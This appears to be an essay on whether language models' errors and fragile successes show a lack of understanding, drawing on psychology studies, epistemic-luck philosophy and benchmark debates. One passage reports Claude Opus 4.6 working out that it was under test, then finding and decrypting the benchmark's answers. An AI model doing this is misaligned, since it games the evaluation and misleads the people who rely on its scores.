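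Models sometimes correct their errors too. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, Chinchilla's answers on the simpler inference task went from strongly biased to nearly perfect after it was given a few worked examples, though examples did not remove the content effects overall. GPT-4o rejected its own bad rhyme when asked about it separately. A fair test would be to point out the error to a person and a model without revealing the answer, then check whether each does better on new problems of the same type.

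Another reply is that human errors come from known limits of attention and memory, which are separate from understanding. This explanation works well for sentences with too many nested clauses, because memory limits predict which ones people will find hard. It works less well for the number 798, which is short and stays in view. Lupyan argues that such errors arise because people's mental categories never fully separate a rule from the details of the case. If that is right, a systematic error can be part of how a mind normally applies a rule it knows, and we can't assume that every such error in a model means the model lacks the rule.

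### Errors that people don't make

Human error can't excuse a model's mistake on a question that people find easy. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They tested seven models and 400 people on 40 simple questions about who did what to whom. One text said that John deceived Mary and that "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered all 40 questions three times, and each person answered 20 of them three times.

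The models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best with 83%, while Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that a typical person had about a 96% chance of answering a typical question correctly, compared with about 44% for the models when they could answer at length and 69% when the prompt asked for one word. When Google's Gemini was told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, it replied that it couldn't be sure whether Franck had been read to without knowing more about what John was reading.

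Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models "lack a real understanding of language", but the 44% partly reflects the scoring. When free to write more than one word, a model could lose credit for a mistake anywhere in a long reply, while people still gave one-word answers and so had no chance to contradict themselves. In the one-word condition, the researchers counted only the first relevant statement.

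Half of the questions also had "no" as the right answer only because the text didn't mention the event in question. If Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, someone may still have kissed Molly. A model that answered that the text left this open would be applying a stricter standard than most people do, without misreading the sentence. The scoring gave credit for long answers that were merely indirect, so this stricter standard probably explains only some of the gap.

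Comparing the models' average with the people's average also doesn't help show what language models can understand, because the weakest models pull their average down. Dentella and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with the best-performing people, 51 of whom made no mistakes. The other 349 people also fell short of that standard. Comparing GPT-4 with a typical person is fairer, and its score of 83% was still well below the typical person's.

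So the study is reasonable evidence that the models of the winter of 2023–24 made errors that people rarely make, even if it overstates how many. We can't infer from it how current models would do. Leading models of early 2026 still did far worse than adults on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles. GPT-5.2 beat people on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions, but a model can do better than people on average and still make mistakes that people don't.

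### Comparing models with real people

Both sides of this dispute can go wrong by guessing how people would perform. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other systems against an inflated picture of people. This error leads us to overlook abilities the systems have, unlike the more familiar error of seeing human minds in machines.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applies the idea to four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image fool them, that nobody can interpret their decisions, and that they exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, the Go program AlphaGo trained on more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from many more examples than is commonly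 assumed, and that human decisions are hard to interpret too. He deliberately leaves language aside and doesn't try to prove that neural networks think as people do.

The same bias appears in work on language models. Ullman, for example, mistakenly assumed that his altered stories would be easy for anyone with theory of mind.

It is equally possible to underestimate people. Lampinen and colleagues recruited participants online and paid them £2.50 for a task that most finished in under ten minutes. The participants' scores show how people answer in those conditions, but treating them as the limit of human reasoning would make the models look better than they are.

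### How far the argument reaches

A model's failure on an item is the weakest evidence that it lacks an ability when people who clearly have the ability often fail the same item. For example, if people accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions 90% of the time, then a model's accepting one is little reason to think that it can't reason. Ullman's altered stories are an intermediate case, because people failed half of the similar stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them.

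Much depends on how broadly one defines a kind of error. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses question with the changed riddle in which models call a male surgeon the boy's mother. Both errors may arise when a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly. But people and models could share this cause and still err at different rates, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the riddle. On Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, adults failed about 20% of the time and models about half the time. People also sometimes answer too quickly, which can explain how such errors are possible but doesn't make them as harmless as errors on the syllogisms.

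Some of the models' failures have no matching human error. For example, GPT-4 had trouble with grids whose blank had moved and with ciphers that shift letters by two places, and GPT-3 completely failed to recall invented facts in reverse. Anyone who thinks the models had the relevant ability in these cases has to explain the failures another way, such as by a lack of room to write out steps, and test that explanation on the models themselves.

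## Is success that breaks easily only luck?

A model may solve a problem but would have failed with one more clause in the prompt. A critic could argue that success that breaks easily is luck, and that nobody understands anything by luck, so a brittle model doesn't understand. Philosophers have studied similar cases in people since the 1960s under the name of epistemic luck, which means luck in being right. Their work gives reasons to doubt both of the critic's premises.

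### Two ways to be right by luck

Someone who correctly guesses that the top card of a shuffled deck is the jack of hearts doesn't know that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* explains that most philosophers before 1963 thought the guesser lacked only good reasons, and that a true belief supported by good reasons was knowledge. Edmund Gettier then described people who had such beliefs but still lacked knowledge.

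In one of Edmund Gettier's cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. She concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though she has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the Ford and is driving a rental car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and she has good reasons for it, yet nearly everyone agrees that she doesn't know it. In a simpler example from Roderick Chisholm, you see what looks like a sheep in a field and conclude that there is a sheep there. You are looking at a shaggy dog, but a real sheep is standing behind it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls the luck in such cases intervening luck, because it comes between the belief and the fact.

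Luck can also lie in the surroundings. In an example that Alvin Goldman made famous, Henry drives past a barn, sees it clearly and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the area is full of fake barns, fronts that look real from the road, and Henry happens to have looked at the only real one. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. Many philosophers say that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, though opinions differ more than in the sheep case.

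A model's brittle right answer could resemble either case. If a model correctly judges that one sentence follows from another, but only because they share words, it has reached the truth through something other than their meaning, much as the dog led someone to a true belief about the sheep. If a model solves the problem about Oliver's kiwis properly, but would have got it wrong had the problem mentioned that some were small, it is more like Henry.

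### Safety and sensitivity

Henry's belief fails a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Philosophers usually describe this using nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone that differ only slightly from what happened. Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, uses Pritchard's version, which requires the belief to be true in most nearby worlds, and in all the very close ones, where the person forms it in the same way. In some very close worlds, Henry looks at a fake barn and is wrong.

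Sensitivity, a condition proposed by Robert Nozick, asks what would have happened if the belief had been false. A belief is sensitive if the person would then not have held it. Writing $B(p)$ for believing $p$, the two conditions are

$$\text{safety: } B(p) \Rightarrow p \ \text{ in nearby worlds}, \qquad \text{sensitivity: } \neg p \Rightarrow \neg B(p) \ \text{ in the nearest worlds where } \neg p .$$

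The two conditions concern different possible worlds, although they look like the same statement turned round. In Ernest Sosa's example, you drop a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believe that it will soon be in the basement. If it had snagged on the way, you would have believed the same, so your belief isn't sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so your belief is safe, and most people would say that you know where the bag is going.

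Researchers test both conditions in language models, although they seldom use these names. Paraphrasing a riddle tests whether a right answer is safe. Changing the riddle so that the surgeon is the boy's father tests whether the answer "his mother" is sensitive, because that answer is now false. A model that still answers "his mother" fails the sensitivity test. But its answer to the original riddle may be as safe as your belief about the rubbish if people hardly ever ask the altered version.

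### Can someone understand by luck?

Much of the debate about luck and understanding concerns an imagined house fire. Nero comes home to find his house burning and asks a firefighter why. She tells him, correctly, that a breaker box was faulty. Nero doesn't realise that most of the people in uniform around him are on their way to a costume party. He could easily have asked one of them and believed a wrong answer.

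Jonathan Kvanvig had already argued in 2003 that understanding tolerates this sort of luck. He imagined someone who can answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, but who happened to learn this history from the only accurate books when most history books were wrong. Her answers may be too lucky to count as knowledge, but Kvanvig held that she still understands, because understanding depends on how she connects the information and not on where she got it.

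Pritchard, who devised Nero's case, accepts only part of this. He thinks Nero understands why his house burned down, because he asked a real expert and got a real explanation. But Pritchard says Nero wouldn't understand if he had asked a partygoer who hit on the right answer by chance. If he is right, a person can understand something despite environmental luck, but not despite intervening luck.

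Stephen Grimm replied to Kvanvig with a case in which Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer touch a chestnut on an anvil, and the chestnut shatters. She correctly concludes that the blow was the cause. The blacksmith normally heats the anvil until the chestnut bursts by itself, and times his hammer to land at that moment, but today he forgot to heat it. Grimm holds that our judgements about whether people like Becky understand vary with our judgements about whether they know.

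Khalifa also doubts that understanding tolerates more luck than knowledge does. He argues that Nero was lucky in the evidence he received, and that this kind of luck often doesn't prevent knowledge. For example, if Jesse James's mask slips as he leaves a bank, a bystander who happens to see his face knows who robbed it. Khalifa adds that Nero may not understand much, because nothing in the story suggests that he could tell a good explanation of the fire from a bad one.

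So Khalifa offers a different case. Fiona, a real firefighter, studies the embers and correctly blames the breaker box for the fire. A grounding wire also shorted at the same moment. It didn't cause the fire, but if it had, it would have left exactly the same traces, and Fiona never considered that possibility. Khalifa argues that someone who can't rule out an explanation that could easily have been true isn't a reliable judge of explanations, and that lucky understanding is at best a second-rate substitute for knowing why.

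Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, thinks both sides are wrong about what the luck applies to. Knowledge concerns a single belief, but understanding concerns how a person takes things to be related, so what matters is whether that whole picture could easily have been wrong. Given what Nero had been told, his picture could not easily have been wrong, but Claudius's could. An honest electrician tells Claudius that a breaker box caused the fire at Nero's house, and Claudius correctly infers that overheated wires set the wood alight. But every other house in the city has new breaker boxes, which cause fires by throwing sparks onto things in the basement. At any of the other burning houses, Claudius would have formed the same picture and been wrong, so Boyd says he doesn't understand this fire either.

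Belkoniene (2022) disagrees in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*. On this view, Claudius understands why Nero's house burned down and is wrong only about which other fires are like it. Scientists used the regular repetition of atoms in crystals to explain the sharp patterns that crystals make when X-rays pass through them. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported a material that makes such patterns without that repetition. They had found a limit to the explanation, but nobody concluded that scientists had misunderstood ordinary crystals.

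Khalifa can grant that Claudius understands and still say that he would understand better without the luck. To test this, Belkoniene changes Fiona's story so that, as far as she knows, the city has replaced all the old grounding wires, and she has good reason not to suspect that one remains. A colleague who knows that this house was missed takes extra readings and rules out the wire. The colleague's belief is safer, but Fiona grasps equally well how the breaker box caused the fire. Belkoniene concludes that environmental luck need not lower the degree of understanding. Intervening luck, as Khalifa describes it, always lowers it, because the person then has only one of two correct explanations.

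Belkoniene seems right about single events. Understanding a type of problem is different, because in the working sense it requires right answers across the cases that type covers. By that standard, Claudius's mistake about where his explanation applies is a mistake about the thing he is supposed to understand. A model that solves one kiwi problem and misjudges the next is in the same position. How many other problems of that type it would get wrong matters more than whether its success was lucky.

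### Which prompts are near?

A model's answer is safe if the same process correctly answers nearly all nearby prompts. Suppose a model solves a word problem, then correctly answers all 20 paraphrases of it but only 4 of 20 versions with an irrelevant clause added. Its answer looks safe if only the paraphrases count as nearby, but it isn't safe if the versions with the added clause count equally, because the model is then right on only 24 of 40 nearby prompts, or 60%.

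One could weight the prompts by how often people send them. If one prompt in 20 contains such a clause, the model is right on $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 96\%$ of them. That is the right figure for deciding whether to rely on the model, but it is a strange measure of understanding, because it would rise if people stopped including such clauses. The alternative is to count a prompt as near when the change shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the problem. This fits the question better, but it requires researchers to agree on what shouldn't matter, and the dispute over those clauses showed that they don't always agree.

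Even success on all 20 paraphrases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that fails on one paraphrase in ten would still get them all right about 12% of the time.

It is also unclear what counts as "the same process". One run of a model fits many descriptions, such as "answering a prompt", "solving a school problem" and "solving a school problem with no irrelevant clause". Under the broadest description, the model's mistakes about chess count against its arithmetic, while under the narrowest, even its failures on school problems with irrelevant clauses don't count. Philosophers call this the generality problem. They first raised it against theories that define knowledge by the reliability of the process behind a belief, and they have no agreed solution for people.

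Researchers can at least look inside a model. Qu and Gomes found that an irrelevant clause makes Llama 3.3 70B form a wrong plan at a particular stage of its processing. One could describe this as the usual process going wrong, or as a different process that the clause triggers. Their experiment can't show which description is right, but it rules out some others, such as that the model had the right plan and made a mistake in the final calculation.

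Sums raise a further difficulty, because 27 + 62 could not have equalled anything but 89. By the usual definition, then, a model that writes "89" after every sum has a safe answer to this one. Sensitivity doesn't help, for the same reason. The remedy is to check how the same process does on neighbouring questions such as 27 + 63, where this model fails. Counting right answers over prompts, as in the definition for models above, already does this. But someone still has to decide which questions count as neighbours, such as whether to include 27 + 62 in base 9.

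### A limit on how robust success can be

If safety is good, one might demand that every right answer have it. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that a similar demand asks for too much. A model shows some behaviour robustly on an input if it also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs. Hornischer writes $\Box\varphi$ for showing behaviour $\varphi$ robustly and $\Diamond\varphi$ for not robustly failing to show it, which amounts to showing it on at least one similar input. The result assumes a very weak logic and four principles about trustworthy behaviour:

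- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- Robustness: if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if there is an input on which the model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, there is also an input on which it robustly doesn't show it.
- Moore-closure: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour of either showing $\varphi$ or robustly not showing it. In other words, we can also trust that no small change will trick the model into $\varphi$.

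Each sounds reasonable, but together they imply that for every trustworthy behaviour

$$\Diamond\varphi \leftrightarrow \Box\varphi .$$

If a model that shows the behaviour on one input also shows it on all similar inputs, trustworthy behaviour could not have a boundary where small changes alter the result. Most useful classifiers need such boundaries.

A special case shows why. Suppose "similar" means within some fixed distance, and any permitted image can be gradually changed into any other through permitted images. If a model labels one image "2" but not another, a chain of permitted images connects the two, each within the fixed distance of the next. If the label were always robust, the second image in the chain would also be labeled "2", then the third, and so on to the last, contradicting the assumption that the last isn't. So a label that is always robust must apply to every permitted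 image or to none.

Hornischer considers two ways to avoid the problem, both of which give up the Countermodels principle. One lets the required distance shrink near a boundary, but then almost any neural classifier counts as robust. The more promising one requires only that the model show the behaviour with high probability on similar inputs. For example, a language model asked for a fact about Paris would robustly mention Paris if its probability of doing so exceeded some threshold.

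The same reasoning applies to answering correctly. If a right answer required right answers on all similar prompts, one mistake would rule out right answers on every prompt linked to it by a chain of small changes. No fallible solver, human or machine, could meet that standard on a connected set of problems. One wrong answer on a similar prompt is therefore not enough to show that a right answer was lucky, and the number of similar prompts answered wrongly matters more.

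Hornischer suggests, by analogy, that robustness relates to trustworthy behaviour as safety relates to knowledge. A network that recognises a stop sign, but would read it as a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it, would be the counterpart of a Gettier case. The fake-barn case seems a closer match, because the network may be responding to the real sign, and the problem is that it would misread similar images.

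### Do models know what they get right?

Whether a model counts as knowing something depends on which philosopher's definition of knowledge is used. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five definitions into tests for language models and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition. The table shows the share who agreed or disagreed.

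| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that can't be analysed further | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

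The virtue definition, the most popular with philosophers, deals with luck most directly, since it requires a person to reach the truth because they were aiming at it in the right way. Fierro and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good test for this in a model. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split.

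To illustrate the tests, the researchers asked the small model Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The version of the true-belief definition they tested requires a belief to fit with everything else the model believes, so the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this by the justification definition, because it could explain step by step why they are mammals, and by the prediction definition, because what it believed about mammals is usually true.

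The contradiction is doubtful, though, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs normally mean that mammals in general don't, just as "birds fly" allows for penguins. The example also shows how demanding full consistency is. If knowing a fact required drawing every consequence of it, very few of us would know anything.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

Sometimes a model succeeds but gives the wrong reason. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up small programs by changing the instructions to a compiler, which translates code into a form the processor can run. In each round, the model saw measurements, stated what was slowing the program down and picked one of 12 changes. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurement it had named moved as predicted only 41% of the time. If these figures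 cover the same rounds, at least 31% of the changes worked even though the explanation failed.

In one case, the model's changes to a program were meant to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but that failure rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else.

The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier, with direct access to the error and other signs of trouble. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. In one case, it correctly identified that a new training method had made training unstable and applied a standard remedy, but the error on held-out images then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

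Chacón Sartori describes the successes with the compiler as epistemic luck. That description fits the model's explanations better than its choice of changes. The same paper suggests that the changes worked because the model had absorbed rules of thumb from decades of advice about compilers. If so, the successes were not accidental, just as it wasn't luck when people eased pain with willow bark before anyone knew why it worked. The model could have a fairly safe way of choosing changes without understanding why they help.

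Its failure to understand why the program sped up doesn't depend on luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes that most philosophers think a false explanation can't give you an understanding of why something happened. If faulty wiring burned down your house and you blame an arsonist, you don't understand why it burned down, however good your reasons were.

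The figures need some caution because an explanation counted as wrong if the effect it described was too small to measure or came through something unmeasured. Programs also give few direct signs of what happens inside a processor. The success rate isn't stable either. In a separate experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, its average success rate with the compiler never exceeded about 33%. With extended reasoning, mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs improved less.

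### A strong player with a blind spot

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. By early 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues had trained another program to look for its weaknesses, and this program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. It did so by drawing KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

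Before anyone found the trick, KataGo's wins against professionals were about as safe as wins can be, because no opponent was likely to play that way. Once the trick was public, KataGo could easily have faced an opponent who knew it, so the same wins became less safe even though KataGo itself had not changed. If understanding belongs to the player and not to its surroundings, KataGo can't have lost any when a paper came out, which is a good reason not to equate understanding with safety.

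The trick revealed that KataGo had never had a reliable way to judge whether a ring of stones was in danger, a judgement that is basic to Go. The losses are strong evidence that it doesn't fully understand when stones can be captured, but weak evidence that it isn't good at Go, since a player has to be good to beat professionals repeatedly.

In Sosa's account of skill, a performance is accurate if it succeeds, and apt if it succeeds through the performer's ability. If one gust of wind blows an archer's arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate but not apt. If the air happens to stay still on a day when a gust could easily have spoiled the shot, the archer still hits the target through skill, so the shot is apt but not safe. KataGo's wins against professionals are still apt even though it loses to the ring.

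Conversely, Clever Hans's answers were fairly safe from error as long as the questioner knew the answer, but they did not come from an ability to add.

Deciding whether a model's brittle success is apt therefore requires evidence about what produced it. Llama 3.3 70B's right answers to problems without an irrelevant clause seem to depend a good deal on an ability that the clause disrupts, since Qu and Gomes could undo many of the model's failures by intervening inside it. BERT's right answers about the actor who paid the judge seem to have come from matching words, so they would not have been apt even on a test where matching words never led to a wrong answer.

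## If newer models stop making these errors, does that show understanding?

Many of the best-known failures come from models that hardly anyone uses now, and some of those failures have disappeared. In 2021 all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spaced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

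Models from the same months can still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ask how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

If an error was evidence against understanding, its disappearance might seem to be evidence for it. That depends on why the error disappeared.

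### Three ways to lose an error

Suppose a model used to fail at long multiplication and now succeeds. It may have gained a more general ability, such as carrying digits reliably whatever the numbers are. Its developers may have trained it on long multiplications, so it improved at those and little else. Or it may be writing a short program to do the multiplication for it.

Testing a model on problems written after its training rules out memory of those exact problems, but the developers may still have trained it on many others of the same kind. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes an experiment in which BERT learned to solve logic puzzles almost perfectly. When the researchers picked puzzles from the same range in a slightly different way, BERT's accuracy fell close to chance on the harder ones. It had learned statistical quirks of how they picked the training puzzles. New kinds of variation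 are therefore a better test than new problems from the same source. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* notes that biases which developers reduce in one context often return in another, as we would expect if the training had fixed only the cases it covered.

The best evidence for a general ability is success at tasks that nobody trained the model to do. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to providing such tasks. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 98.6% on games kept back from the public and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI could have trained the model on the public sample games, but that would probably not be enough for it to win new ones so efficiently.

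At the same setting, the model scored 98.6% when its reasoning was preserved from one request to the next, but only 62.7% when it could carry forward just the notes it chose to keep. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it would be odd to call preserving the model's reasoning a workaround.

Researchers can check whether a success depends on a tool by taking the tool away, and Kelly and colleagues excluded tools from their exam. Using a tool isn't always an evasion, because a model may need the ability in question to choose what to compute. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why progress has become hard to measure, describes a clearer evasion. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a test of finding obscure facts online. After hundreds of searches on one question, it considered whether it was taking a benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers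 to all 1,266 questions. This took considerable skill of a different kind from what the test was meant to measure.

### How different must a new question be?

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it is using memory. In early 2026, Huxiu reports, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a programming error to fix from SWE-bench Verified, a public test. To pass, the model had to add a parameter with a particular name, which could not be worked out from the instructions or the code. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered a similar parameter from a later version of the code, and it passed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test in February. It had also checked 138 problems that models kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so failures on many of these problems were poor evidence of what the models could do.

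It is harder to say when a variant of a known question counts as new. Changing the numbers prevents a model from repeating a memorized answer. On one science test that Fodor describes, GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor thinks new numbers are not enough, because a model can also learn the form and structure of the questions. Researchers call this task contamination. But a pupil who has learned the structure of a type of problem has learned much of what the teacher wanted to teach. If that always counted as contamination, success on a familiar type of problem could never be evidence of understanding.

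The value of a new question as a test of understanding depends more on which other explanations for a correct answer it rules out than on how much it differs from the old question. A model that had memorised "his mother" as the answer to the surgeon riddle would still be right if nearly every word were paraphrased, but it would be wrong after a much smaller edit that made the surgeon the boy's father. Suppose a model that understands the riddle passes either version 90% of the time, while one relying on memory passes the paraphrase 90% of the time and the altered version 5% of the time. Passing the altered version then favours understanding by 18 to one, while passing the paraphrase favours neither explanation.

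Whether a question is new therefore depends on the shortcut a model uses. A version of the problem about Oliver's kiwis with different numbers is new to a model that has memorized the answer 190, but not to one that has memorized the formula $3x + y$.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, but it may have learned the methods that solve it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution already in the literature towards combining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They say it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. One of the clearer cases is from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from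 a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before.

A sceptic could insist that even this is only recombination of training data. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro replies that mathematicians also learn by studying related problems, and nobody holds it against them. Gilestro accepts checking tests for overlap with training data, but objects to dismissing every success because the model has read so much.

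### What each side has to concede

Anyone who counts a failure against a model must also count a pass on the same test in its favor. Suppose again that a model would fail a test 30% of the time if it could do arithmetic and 90% of the time if it couldn't. A critic who is 20% confident that the model can do arithmetic should become less confident after a failure, but a pass should raise the critic's confidence to 64%.

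The critic can discount a newer model's success if the developers probably trained it on that kind of test. Suppose that, after such training, a model without the ability would pass 60% of the time and a model with it 90%. A pass then raises the critic's confidence that the model has the ability only from 20% to 27%. But this objection relies on a claim about the model's training, which the critic should be willing to drop if the model also passes new kinds of variation.

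A newer model's success doesn't show that critics were wrong about the older one. GPT-3.5 may well have been following a familiar plot when it said that Sam expected chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn, even if its successors answer correctly. The success is much stronger evidence against a claim about all language models, such as that no system trained to predict text could ever solve such problems.

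Someone who says an error had nothing to do with understanding can't then treat its correction as strong evidence that the model now understands. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because of something like a limit of perception. If so, a newer model that counts them correctly may only have better access to the letters, or may have learned the answer to a famous question.

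When a model's failure is excused because the task is very hard, success on the same task can still count in the model's favor. Every mathematician had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model's failure to prove it was no sign that it didn't understand mathematics, but succeeding is still very strong evidence of mathematical ability. For the same reason, the low scores on Adamczewski and Bloom's test of 68 open problems are only weak evidence against understanding. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored zero with a budget of $300 per problem.

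### Fodor's case against benchmarks

Fodor argues that higher benchmark scores are weak evidence of models' general competence. Companies compete for these scores, so they choose training data and methods that raise them. Practising for an IQ test raises people's scores but makes the test a worse guide to how they will do on other tasks. Fodor expects this problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly. In one study, training models on the practice portions of some benchmarks doubled their scores on those benchmarks and in some cases lowered their scores on other tests.

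Fodor also thinks that a problem which requires insight from people may not require it from a model. FrontierMath checks only the final numerical answer, so a model might reach it by a sophisticated guess. OpenAI also helped fund FrontierMath and had some of the solutions. Fodor doubts that reasoning models will change much, and suggests that they match and imitate steps from their training data without learning a problem's structure.

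The objection about guessing is now much weaker in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A guessed final answer wouldn't pass that check, and OpenAI can't have had the solutions in advance.

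The broader claim, that scores are a poor guide to other kinds of work, has held up better. In November 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of benchmark scores. So a top score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Scores may still be informative about such work, because a model could fall short of that standard and be far more useful than its predecessors.

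### Do sceptics keep moving the standard?

Gilestro accuses many sceptics of changing their criteria whenever a model meets them. One example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2023 pointed to language models' brittleness, their failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. Gilestro says that models have since overcome several of these weaknesses, but that Floridi's verdict stayed the same and the argument shifted from models' performance to how they achieve it.

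Gilestro wants sceptics to say what a model would have to do to change their minds. Their criterion must be measurable, count equally as evidence in a person or an animal, and be fixed in advance. These demands are reasonable, and they apply to defenders too, who should say beforehand which failures they would not excuse.

A test can change while the standard stays the same, though. People once took good chess as a sign of general intelligence, but chess programs then showed that a machine could play well without it. ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in its series, but ARC Prize still describes the goal as learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Different sceptics who object at different times can also look like one sceptic who keeps changing position. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers had rejected the Turing test long before any model passed it.

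### Does a proof make up for a miscounted mug?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. On a single scale, a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would rank so high that miscounting mugs would hardly matter. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that this isn't so for current AI. If that's right, a model that can prove the hypothesis may still be unable to count mugs, and its miscounts are poor evidence that it doesn't understand the proof.

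Abilities have to be judged separately, but they overlap. Writing a long, correct proof requires a model to keep track of what follows from what, so it is strong evidence against the claim that the model can't reason logically. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can work out what Sam believes is in the bag.

The mug question comes from the part of the exam that tests vision, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded. Their questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of the groups. A model with an independent 97% chance on each question would get all four right 89% of the time, so occasional slips could account for most of the drop. These models also got at least one question right in every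 group, so there is no sign that any of them completely lacked one of the abilities. The questions were unusually hard for models, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly earlier in 2026.

Some of the remaining unevenness is harder to test for. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course into something fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Like the models that knew a slotted spoon can't hold water but planned to carry water in one anyway, it didn't use an ability it had until someone asked.
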